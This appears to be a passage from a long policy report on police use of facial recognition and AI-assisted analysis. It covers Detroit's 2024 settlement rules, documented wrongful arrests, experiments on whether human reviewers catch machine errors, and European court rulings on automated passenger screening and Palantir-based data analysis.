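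A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose detectives think their suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If detectives found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would look no more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and the witness might pick them 10% of the time. Being picked would then raise the chance of guilt to 86% (0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)). If facial recognition found the suspect, an innocent one would probably be a lookalike, whom the witness might pick 50% of the time. Being picked would then raise the chance of guilt to only 55% (0.6/(0.6 + 0.5)).

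The witness may be honest and equally confident in both cases, so a detective cannot tell them apart from the witness's manner. A better line-up procedure would be of limited help. Detectives need a reason other than appearance to suspect the person.

### What Detroit agreed to in 2024

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The new rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

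The most important of Detroit's rules on face matches concern photo line-ups. Before officers hold one, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independent of the match suggests that the suspect committed the crime. The line-up can't include an image that came from the facial recognition search, and only someone who saw the culprit in person can view it. An investigator who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and no one may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

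Officers also cannot make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up, which a rule treating matches only as leads had still allowed. They need additional independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.

Other rules require a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each lead. EU law has a similar two-person rule for some biometric matches. The report on the lead must show the original probe image, any changes examiners made to it, and anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. Officers must attach the report to any warrant request that names the person, and prosecutors must receive it if they bring charges. A judge can then see that an "identification" began with a blurred video still, which a detective's summary might not mention.

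The second examiner's review may catch careless mistakes, but the two examiners' agreement is not independent evidence about the crime. Both compare the same two photographs, and in laboratory experiments, seeing the software's suggestions has swayed such judgments.

The settlement also required the department to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a search produced a lead and police then made an arrest or obtained a warrant. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each arrest and notify prosecutors of any that lacked it. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

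### Detroit since the settlement

Lengel (2026) reported in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* that Detroit's police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, according to Biometric Update. The settlement is the most likely reason for the fall, although the numbers alone can't prove it.

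The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) reports zero searches that violated policy in 2025. This is the department's own count, and it covers only searches. The worst errors in the Williams and Woodruff cases came afterwards, in the line-up and the decision to arrest, and a search that follows every rule can still lead to an unlawful line-up. There was also only one lead in the whole year, so officers had little opportunity to break the rules on what they may do with leads.

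The audit would be much better evidence, because it covers more than six years of arrests. It was due by about the end of 2024, but its results do not appear to be public. Even a finding that most arrests had independent support would be useful, since it would show that the wrongful arrests were exceptions.

The rules also require an annual evaluation of how well the technology works, including the number of cases in which it helped. The police board heard a presentation on the subject in April 2025, according to Ziyad's notes, *Board of Police Commissioners* (2025). But the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. The technology seems hard to evaluate properly without those figures.

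All nine requests in 2025 were for Black males, so errors would fall on Black residents. This does not by itself show that officers chose cases unfairly, because Detroit is a majority-Black city and nine is a small number. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most algorithms were more likely to misidentify people of colour, women and older people, though the differences were very small for the most accurate algorithms.

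### Checks that police elsewhere skipped

Other police departments have also treated a match as more than a lead. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), the Washington Post's national investigation, *Arrested by AI* (2025), found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any other evidence. Most of these departments also failed to collect basic information such as alibis. The figure counts departments, so it doesn't show how often each one made such arrests.

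In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests based on face matches. By spring 2026 the ACLU had counted 14, which Yu and Wessler describe in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*. At least seven of the 14 followed a line-up that included the person the software had suggested. In several cases, evidence pointing away from the suspect was already available or easy to obtain.

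| Person arrested | Police force that relied on the match | Evidence pointing away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint tests, which police did not wait for |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Three Maryland counties | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | Eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

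Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes from the Post's investigation that the fault lies with police practice. That is largely right, since checking by phone or with a tape measure could have prevented some of these arrests. But when the software is wrong, it picks out innocent people who resemble the culprit. An officer or witness comparing two photographs will notice the resemblance, which makes the mistake harder to reject than a random wrong name.

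### Matches hidden from courts

A judge who decides whether to issue a warrant is another human check, but can assess only the facts in the application. In October 2024 the Post reported that officers often used wording that obscured their use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how mention of facial recognition can be lost from a police file. Someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. A member of the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other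 counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

The unexplained face match now sounded like something a person knew. According to Yu and Wessler, police did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail. Police in the first county at least knew where the name came from and could have asked more questions. Police in the other two had less reason to be suspicious, like the safety advisory group that received West Midlands Police's report of a football match that never took place.

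Robert Dillon's lawsuit alleges a more deliberate omission. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for his arrest after facial recognition linked him to an attempt to lure a child at a McDonald's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application left out a number-plate search that had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. The application also allegedly did not mention that the probe image was poor or that Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's. If this is true, police looked for independent evidence but did not tell the judge that it contradicted the match.

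Hiding a match can also put a serious prosecution at risk. In an Ohio murder case, police used facial recognition to identify Qeyeon Tolbert and obtained a warrant to search his home, where they found a gun they said was the murder weapon. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that police had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the software, and that a trial judge excluded the evidence they found. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Disclosing the match when applying for the warrant would have removed at least this ground for challenging it.

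### Lawsuits and new rules in 2026

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed both missing corroboration and incomplete warrant applications. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in Florence, Kentucky, alleging that the detective relied only on facial recognition to accuse him of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution does not let police arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

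Meredith also found "good reason" to think no one would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue and denies the detective immunity at this stage. It does not decide whether he is liable, and he denies wrongdoing. Other federal courts don't have to follow the ruling, but lawyers can cite its clear statement. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local police department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, so a written policy had not been enough.

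Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who spent about six months in jail, sued over her 2025 arrest on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She alleges that police there treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest, McConvey (2026) reported in September in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*. In a separate lawsuit against police in Reno, Nevada, the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Any city that gives officers a tool without explaining its errors helps cause the mistakes they make with it.

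Some states have begun to turn the lead-only rule into law. Indiana has adopted a protection similar to Detroit's, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Milwaukee's police have stopped using facial recognition, but Blake (2026) reported in September that cases in which they used it earlier are still in the courts (*Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice*).

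### Crimes solved and the missing denominator

Police reasonably defend facial recognition as a way to get leads on serious crimes, and the Ohio case may be an example. BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition* gave an earlier count of the city's searches, reporting that police had used the software to generate leads for 20 robberies and 12 murders, among other crimes. David Martin, a Wayne State University professor who worked with a crime reduction programme in the city, thought this use looked "pretty judicious" and was probably for very serious cases with few leads.

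A tool can be useful in such cases even if it is often wrong. If it suggests ten people for ten unsolved murders and only one suggestion is correct, detectives who check all ten alibis might solve one murder while making nine unnecessary inquiries. But independent evidence is also hardest to find in cases with few leads, so detectives are more tempted to rely on the match. Detroit's rule on line-ups has a drawback in these cases, because detectives who have only a match can't show the suspect's photograph to a robbery victim, even one who may have seen the culprit clearly.

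Whether the benefits justify the errors depends on how many searches police ran and what happened after each one, which nobody has published for the whole country. Counting Osorio, at least 15 wrongful arrests are publicly known. If police had arrested 100 people after a match, the known error rate would be a terrible 15%, but if they had arrested 100,000, it would be 0.015%.

The count of 15 is also incomplete, partly because of concealment. People who don't know that software suggested their name can't report a false match, and neither can their lawyers. Williams's 2021 arrest in Oklahoma didn't appear on the ACLU's list until 2026. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty without learning about the search. The known cases show how the failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

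The case for the technology has the same gap, because a list of solved murders, like the success counts for Memex and TOEX, leaves out the failures and the cases that detectives would have solved anyway. According to BridgeDetroit's *How to find Detroit police crime data*, the city's weekly reports include the number of searches, the crimes involved and the leads produced. To assess the technology, the department would also have to record whether each lead proved correct, what independent evidence officers found, and whether an arrest and conviction followed, which would take very little work at nine searches a year.

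## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Experiments can measure how less time or a differently ordered list changes the number of wrong face matches an examiner accepts, because researchers know in advance which matches are wrong and can change one condition at a time. Detroit's police could learn from their case files how many of their matches were correct, but not how many wrong ones an examiner would have accepted under different conditions.

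Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether detectives catch errors in a machine's analysis of a trafficking network. The closest evidence comes from studies of patrol officers, fingerprint examiners and police supervisors. Some useful studies also tested recruiters, bankers or military cadets.

### Officers who trusted advice they already agreed with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers in an online survey. The officers read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the places.

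The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally prefer. After the cash machine robbery, this was the place near the motorway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either that place or the other one, and sometimes gave a one-sentence explanation.

Officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. They trusted it about 0.38 points more when it matched police intuition. Explanations added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to 0.40, so explanations could matter as much as matching intuition did.

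Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. If so, an officer may well reject a bad recommendation that contradicts a sound hunch, but will probably miss one that confirms a prejudice. A detective who already thinks that anyone booking four hotel rooms must be an organiser would be a poor check on the Dana Reyes lead.

The study provides weaker evidence about officers' behaviour than about their trust. Even advice that contradicted their intuition received a trust score of nearly 5 out of 7. The main analysis does not directly compare how often officers followed the two kinds of advice. Instead, it shows that each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. A 0.38-point difference in trust would then correspond to about 10% higher odds, enough to move an officer from following 60% of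 recommendations to 62%.

The scenarios also had no correct answer, so they could show whether advice influenced officers but not whether officers caught errors. The officers had not used the system before, and Selten and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias mostly appears when people have long relied on a dependable tool.

### Fingerprint examiners who did not know about the test

An automated fingerprint system compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates, much as network software returns a ranked list of clusters. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking affects the person who checks it. They inserted 160 marks into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

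Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom. The examiners had to judge every candidate and made 55,200 comparisons in all.

The examiners failed to identify the matching print in 502 of 1,832 cases, or 27%. The researchers deliberately chose marks of medium and low quality, so this is not a normal error rate. Overall, the matching print's position in the list made no significant difference to these misses, but in fast comparisons examiners were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top. In the study's model, doubling the time spent on a comparison was associated with about a third lower odds of a miss for prints lower down and about a fifth lower odds for prints at the top.

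False identifications were much rarer. There were 49, and 37 of them may have been clerical slips, such as clicking the wrong button. The false identifications clustered at the top of the lists, sometimes when the true match was further down. Resemblance may partly explain this, because the computer had put the most similar wrong prints first. In a second experiment the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and false identifications again clustered near the top. But there were only 31 of them, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

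Dror and Wertheim's test is the most realistic of the group because the participants didn't know they were being watched, which would have changed how they behaved. The results are also relevant to the invented police unit, where an analyst has under five seconds per advertisement. At that speed, the ranking would probably influence which errors the analyst makes as well as which clusters appear on the screen.

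### Overriding the software without correcting it

A reviewer who often disagrees with a tool may still miss its mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs.

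One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, but even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The biased advice still had a modest effect. Participants deciding alone somewhat favoured women, but those with the biased AI discriminated against women and Italians. Neither the warning nor the explanations removed this effect.

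The payments may explain part of this. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most of them could earn the most by always following the AI, biased or not. The experiment therefore tested whether people would give up money to avoid discrimination. It is weaker evidence of whether they can spot a factual error, such as a wrong name match. But police analysts with performance targets face a similar incentive if managers count leads and nobody counts the false ones.

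In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Analysts never get that feedback if no one follows up on the leads they reject.

### Why a person and a program can do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

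People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task, but more accurate than either alone on another. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

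Another, simpler reason is that a more accurate program leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Suppose an analyst rejects 60% of a program's wrong links and mistakenly rejects 10% of its correct ones. If the program gets 60 of 100 links right, the analyst fixes 24 errors and spoils 6 correct answers, which raises the total from 60 to 78. If the program gets 90 right, the analyst, rejecting links at the same rates, fixes 6 errors and spoils 9 correct answers, which lowers the total from 90 to 87.

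A lower total can still be better for the people in the file. In the second case, the analyst cut false links from ten to four but also removed nine true ones. Many police forces should accept that trade-off if a false link can put someone like Dana Reyes on a watchlist and detectives have other ways to find a missing true link. They should be more reluctant if the lost links lead to victims. Accuracy scores usually give false links and missed true links equal weight.

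In more than 95% of the combinations in the analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the work in advance. These combinations did slightly better than either people or software alone, whichever was better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In a trafficking investigation, dividing the work this way might mean that software finds shared phone numbers and detectives find out why two women used the same phone.

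The results also varied greatly between experiments, and all of the experiments predate current AI systems. Software has improved so much since 2023 that it probably now outperforms people on more tasks. People still have an advantage when the answer depends on information that isn't in the data, such as whether someone had borrowed a phone.

### Newer experiments on reports and AI advice

The most relevant experiment on current tools involved Draft One, Axon's program for drafting police reports. Researchers recruited 92 sergeants and more senior officers from across the US, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. According to the ACLU, they reviewed 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The reviewers did not know which ones these were, and Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) quotes the ACLU as saying their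 guesses were "no better than a coin flip".

Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038) but not reliably different in overall quality, according to a summary by co-author Ian Adams that the ACLU published. They approved both kinds of report at the same rate, so if the difference in accuracy is real, experienced supervisors noticed it to some degree but approved the reports regardless.

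The difference in ratings might be due to chance. Reviewers rated six qualities, and if the ratings were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result even with no real difference. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. The ratings are also opinions about accuracy and do not measure the share of errors that supervisors catch.

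Police departments that use Draft One, an AI program for writing police reports, can't easily calculate what share of the AI's errors officers catch. The digital rights group EFF points out that the program keeps no record of which words the AI wrote and which the officer added. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an officer corrected mistakes in the draft or never read it.

Reading a faulty draft may also distort the reviewer's memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report. The same team reports in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in such drafts can distort people's memory and perception of the incident.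 Actively reviewing the report was one of two safeguards that gave partial protection.

The officer checks the draft against their own memory, so if the draft changes that memory, the error will look right. This is a problem for the usual police assumption that the officer who was there can correct the draft. Participants in this experiment had read about an incident. An officer who lived through one may remember it better, but may not if they write ten reports a week.

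*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took a little extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting the Reyes name match also took extra work.

The closest recent test of intelligence work comes from the military. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from three features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

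In the rounds where participants could have checked the answer themselves, the predicted chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time. The public were right 52% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also did the experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets.

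The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as evidence of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers had set at random whether the advice was right, so the description didn't indicate how reliable it was. Cadets who relied on the description were like a police force that relies on a vendor's marketing. Neither group changed its answers much more for an AI than for a human analyst, which suggests that part of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

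A master's project by Akue (2026), *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, is an experiment on investigative analysis itself. The College of Policing's website lists it as due to finish in September 2026. Participants with police or intelligence experience receive an ambiguous counter-terrorism case, and most also see an AI risk score. The listing describes experimental evidence from law enforcement and intelligence as "scarce", although automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare.

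Akue also plans to measure whether analysts feel less responsible once a score seems to have settled the matter, which earlier work has apparently not tested. The project aims for at least 120 people, about 24 in each of five conditions. If the true rates in two conditions were 50% and 75%, a comparison of groups that small would miss the difference more often than it found it. Police forces have so little direct evidence that even a student project of this size fills a gap in the field.

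### What investigators want to be responsible for

Investigators expect to do a lot of checking. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a UK agency about a planned AI system. The investigators wanted help with "enormous" amounts of data and less exposure to distressing material. They ranked accuracy above speed, and one complained that existing tools produced many false positives.

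They saw their job as reviewing inputs an AI might misread and validating its outputs, while technical experts monitored the system. Reviewing inputs could have caught the mistranslated voice message about Dana Reyes's phone. Some were also happy to give the system feedback it could learn from.

Some of these wishes conflict. Properly validating an output uses up some of the time the system saved. Several of the investigators' other requests concern trust. They expected to build trust by using the tool, but long use can also make people careless. They also wanted the tool to flag uncertain outputs. Nowack and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that such scores made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A score may still help investigators decide which outputs to check thoroughly, if tests have shown that low scores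 go with more errors.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

Laws often allow government agencies to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy a rule like that by having a person sign off on each decision, even if that person has no real chance of finding an error.

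Green criticizes policies that require human oversight on two grounds. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Requiring oversight that doesn't work also makes a flawed tool look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer who approved the output.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. Without enough evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm, even with human oversight.

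The most serious reply is that removing the human reviewer would be worse. A detective can learn things that are not in the data and can stop an absurd result before police act on it. Corrêa (2025), writing about the EU's AI Act, gives accountability as another reason for human oversight, because it makes a particular person responsible. A defence lawyer can ask a detective why they believed a link, which is much harder to do with a similarity score.

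The experiments support part of this reply. When people were better than the software, the two together did better than either alone, so removing the people would have reduced accuracy. Removing them would have raised the average score in the cases where the software was better. None of the experiments measured accountability, and a named person is not enough to provide it. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not be used to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions.

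The reply also misses Green's proposal. Green rejects abandoning human oversight and letting governments rely on the algorithm alone, and wants agencies to choose between using the tool with a reviewer and not using it. The evidence on that choice is fairly good for the tools, since people with AI did clearly better on average than people without it. Many tools might pass Green's test, but that average comes from tasks involving hotel reviews and bird photographs, so it can't show that a particular network tool would pass.

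Green's first criticism is somewhat too sweeping. The West Point cadets mostly rejected wrong advice when they could check it, and the fingerprint examiners rarely accepted a false match. Neither result justifies assuming that a tired analyst with 300 advertisements would do as well. Green's criticism also applies only to people who review individual outputs as they appear, not to a supervisor who looks for patterns in a year of leads.

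None of the experiments in this section tests whether oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. The PROBabLE Futures interviews, which found that human review gave false assurance, are better evidence for that claim.

A police force could use closed cases to test whether reviewers catch a tool's errors before it adopts the tool. If investigators have already established who used each phone, analysts from another unit can review the software's links without knowing the answers, and nobody will be stopped or arrested as a result. Small forces may not have enough closed cases for this, which is a reason to pool cases nationally.

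### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Judging before seeing the software's output** is one of the better-supported remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security software, reviews earlier research on humans and reports that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they must first decide for themselves. An analyst can't form an independent view of 200,000 advertisements, but can decide whether "Dana Reyes" and "D. Reyes" are the same person before the matching score appears. People may then defend their first answer, however. If Selten and colleagues are right about confirmation bias, this remedy protects better against the software's mistakes than against the detective's own.

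Explanations of the machine's output had no significant effect on the Dutch officers or across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. The review *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can even increase over-reliance, but that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A link to the line in the hotel register is therefore likely to help an analyst more than the explanation "These records have similar names", which gives a reason to agree. With the link, the analyst can see in seconds that the register has only an initial. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that rejecting the match should be as easy as accepting it.

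A second reviewer helps most when they work independently of the first. If two fingerprint examiners each missed 27% of matches and their misses were unrelated, only about 7% of matches would be missed by both. Real pairs will miss more, because a print that is hard for one examiner is usually hard for the other.

Knowing the first reviewer's conclusion can also change the second's. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave some fingerprint specialists another examiner's conclusions and led one group to believe that these came from a famous expert. The specialists who saw conclusions made fewer errors than those who saw none, but they also reached fewer definite conclusions. Laypeople in a similar experiment did show a bias. For experts, the danger may be reluctance to reach a definite conclusion. That is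 harmless if the police treat "inconclusive" as a reason not to act, but not if they take it to mean that the reviewer has no objection.

The evidence that training helps is weak. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets differed from the public in too many ways to show what training contributed. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) recommends bias-awareness training, based on work with English police forces that was still unpublished in March 2026. Long experience did not help supervisors recognise AI-assisted reports. Practice on real examples with known answers seems more promising than a general warning, since the recruiters and bankers were warned and still followed the biased advice as often as the fair advice.

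**Seeded errors** are known mistakes planted among real outputs, mainly to measure whether the other remedies work. Dror and Wertheim's study shows that this can be done in normal casework. Suppose a police unit plants 40 false links over several months and its analysts reject 30, a catch rate of 75%. If they also reject 60 false links that were not planted, there were probably about 80 of those, and about 20 got through. With only 40 planted links, the true catch rate could be from about 60% to 86%, so between 10 and 40 real errors may remain.

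The estimate is only good if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An obviously false link, such as one between a woman in Boston and a hotel guest in 1954, would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The sources give no direct evidence that planting errors makes reviewers more careful, although knowing that some links are false might discourage them from approving everything. The unit would also need a reliable way to withdraw planted links before anyone acts on them, because a fictional organiser with a real number plate could still cause a traffic stop.

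## Three European court rulings on automated analysis and human review

Courts also have to judge how much human review is worth, because governments often defend an error-prone tool by saying that a person checks its output. Since 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on software that screens air passengers and on a credit score that a bank nearly always followed. Germany's constitutional court has ruled on police software that links records into networks.

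### Screening every air passenger

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national Passenger Information Unit. The data include names, routes, contact details, payments and luggage. Software compares them with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe suspicious ways of travelling. In a review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gave examples such as booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, or flying on a ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card. Such a ticket could lead police to a victim, or to an acquaintance who didn't know the cardholder was a suspect.

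Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. On 21 June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Units may compare passengers with databases of people and objects that police are looking for, but may not mine intelligence databases for anything of interest. A person must review each match before the unit passes it to the police.

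The court held that the reviewer must look for false matches and discriminatory results, and may pass on a name only if there is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Governments must provide enough staff and resources for the reviews, and clear, objective criteria so that different reviewers would treat the same case alike. The unit must keep records of each review. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.

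The software's own criteria must cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. If the invented police unit had followed that rule, its program would have searched for facts that pointed away from Dana Reyes, such as a roofing company's name on the hotel bill.

### Five out of six

The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six people it identified. The court took this from the Commission's review, which reported that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed 0.11% of all passengers on to the authorities. Reviewers therefore cleared about 81% of those flagged, slightly less than five in six. The 2018 rates were 0.25% and 0.04%, so reviewers cleared about 84%.

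These percentages measure reviewers' decisions rather than guilt. Some of the 1,100 were probably innocent too, and reviewers may have cleared some real offenders. But the reviewers clearly weren't approving everything the software gave them.

Many of the errors may have been easy to catch. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) explains that false matches often come from similar names, and that bookings often lack a date of birth. The German system produced 78,179 automatic matches in 2020, about 214 a day. A reviewer who finds a date of birth can rule out someone with the same name in seconds, but there is no equally quick check for a link based on writing style.

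The court accepted the screening despite its error rate, partly because the system had already helped identify dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review. A government that lets this review become a formality therefore weakens the legal case for the whole system.

The court set out what the reviewer needs, which partly answers Green's objection that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe. But Green would also want evidence that the review works, which the court did not ask for.

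### Why the court ruled out self-learning systems

The CJEU gave two reasons for excluding systems that change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. The simpler reason is that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which these systems do not use.

The court also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, individual review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. Suppose a fixed rule flags people who pay cash, book the day before and carry no luggage for a three-week trip. A reviewer can check all three facts and consider an innocent explanation, such as a funeral. If a program instead gives the passenger a score of 0.93 based on hundreds of features whose weights it changed overnight, the reviewer can confirm that the booking exists but has no stated reason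 to assess.

The ruling is less clear about a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. Such a model doesn't rewrite its own criteria, so the court's wording may allow it, but a reviewer could find it as hard to follow as one that does. RedThread, the search tool that adjusts its weights when a detective accepts or rejects a link, is another borderline case. A human prompts each change, but a detective who clicks "yes" has not reviewed the new weights. The ban applies only to passenger screening under this directive, not to police software in general.

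The ruling also limited how much data governments could collect and keep. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the ruling cut the storage period for ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months. Governments can screen only selected flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat. A Council of the EU discussion paper written after the judgment reports that, for some countries, flights within the EU accounted for about three quarters of the units' work. Many delegations commented on how to select flights, and the paper argued that governments had strong operational reasons to continue screening flights within the EU.

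### Linking records that police already hold

The German case is closer to trafficking investigations because it concerns network analysis itself. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program made by the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. A year later it passed a law authorising the program. Hamburg then adopted a nearly identical law but had not used it when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws in *Automated data analysis* (2023).

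In Hesse, 2,099 people had access to the program and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 2,000 of these cases concerned a danger to people or other protected interests. In the other 12,000, the aim was to prevent serious crimes at an earlier stage, and the court ruled only on the power to use the program for this second purpose.

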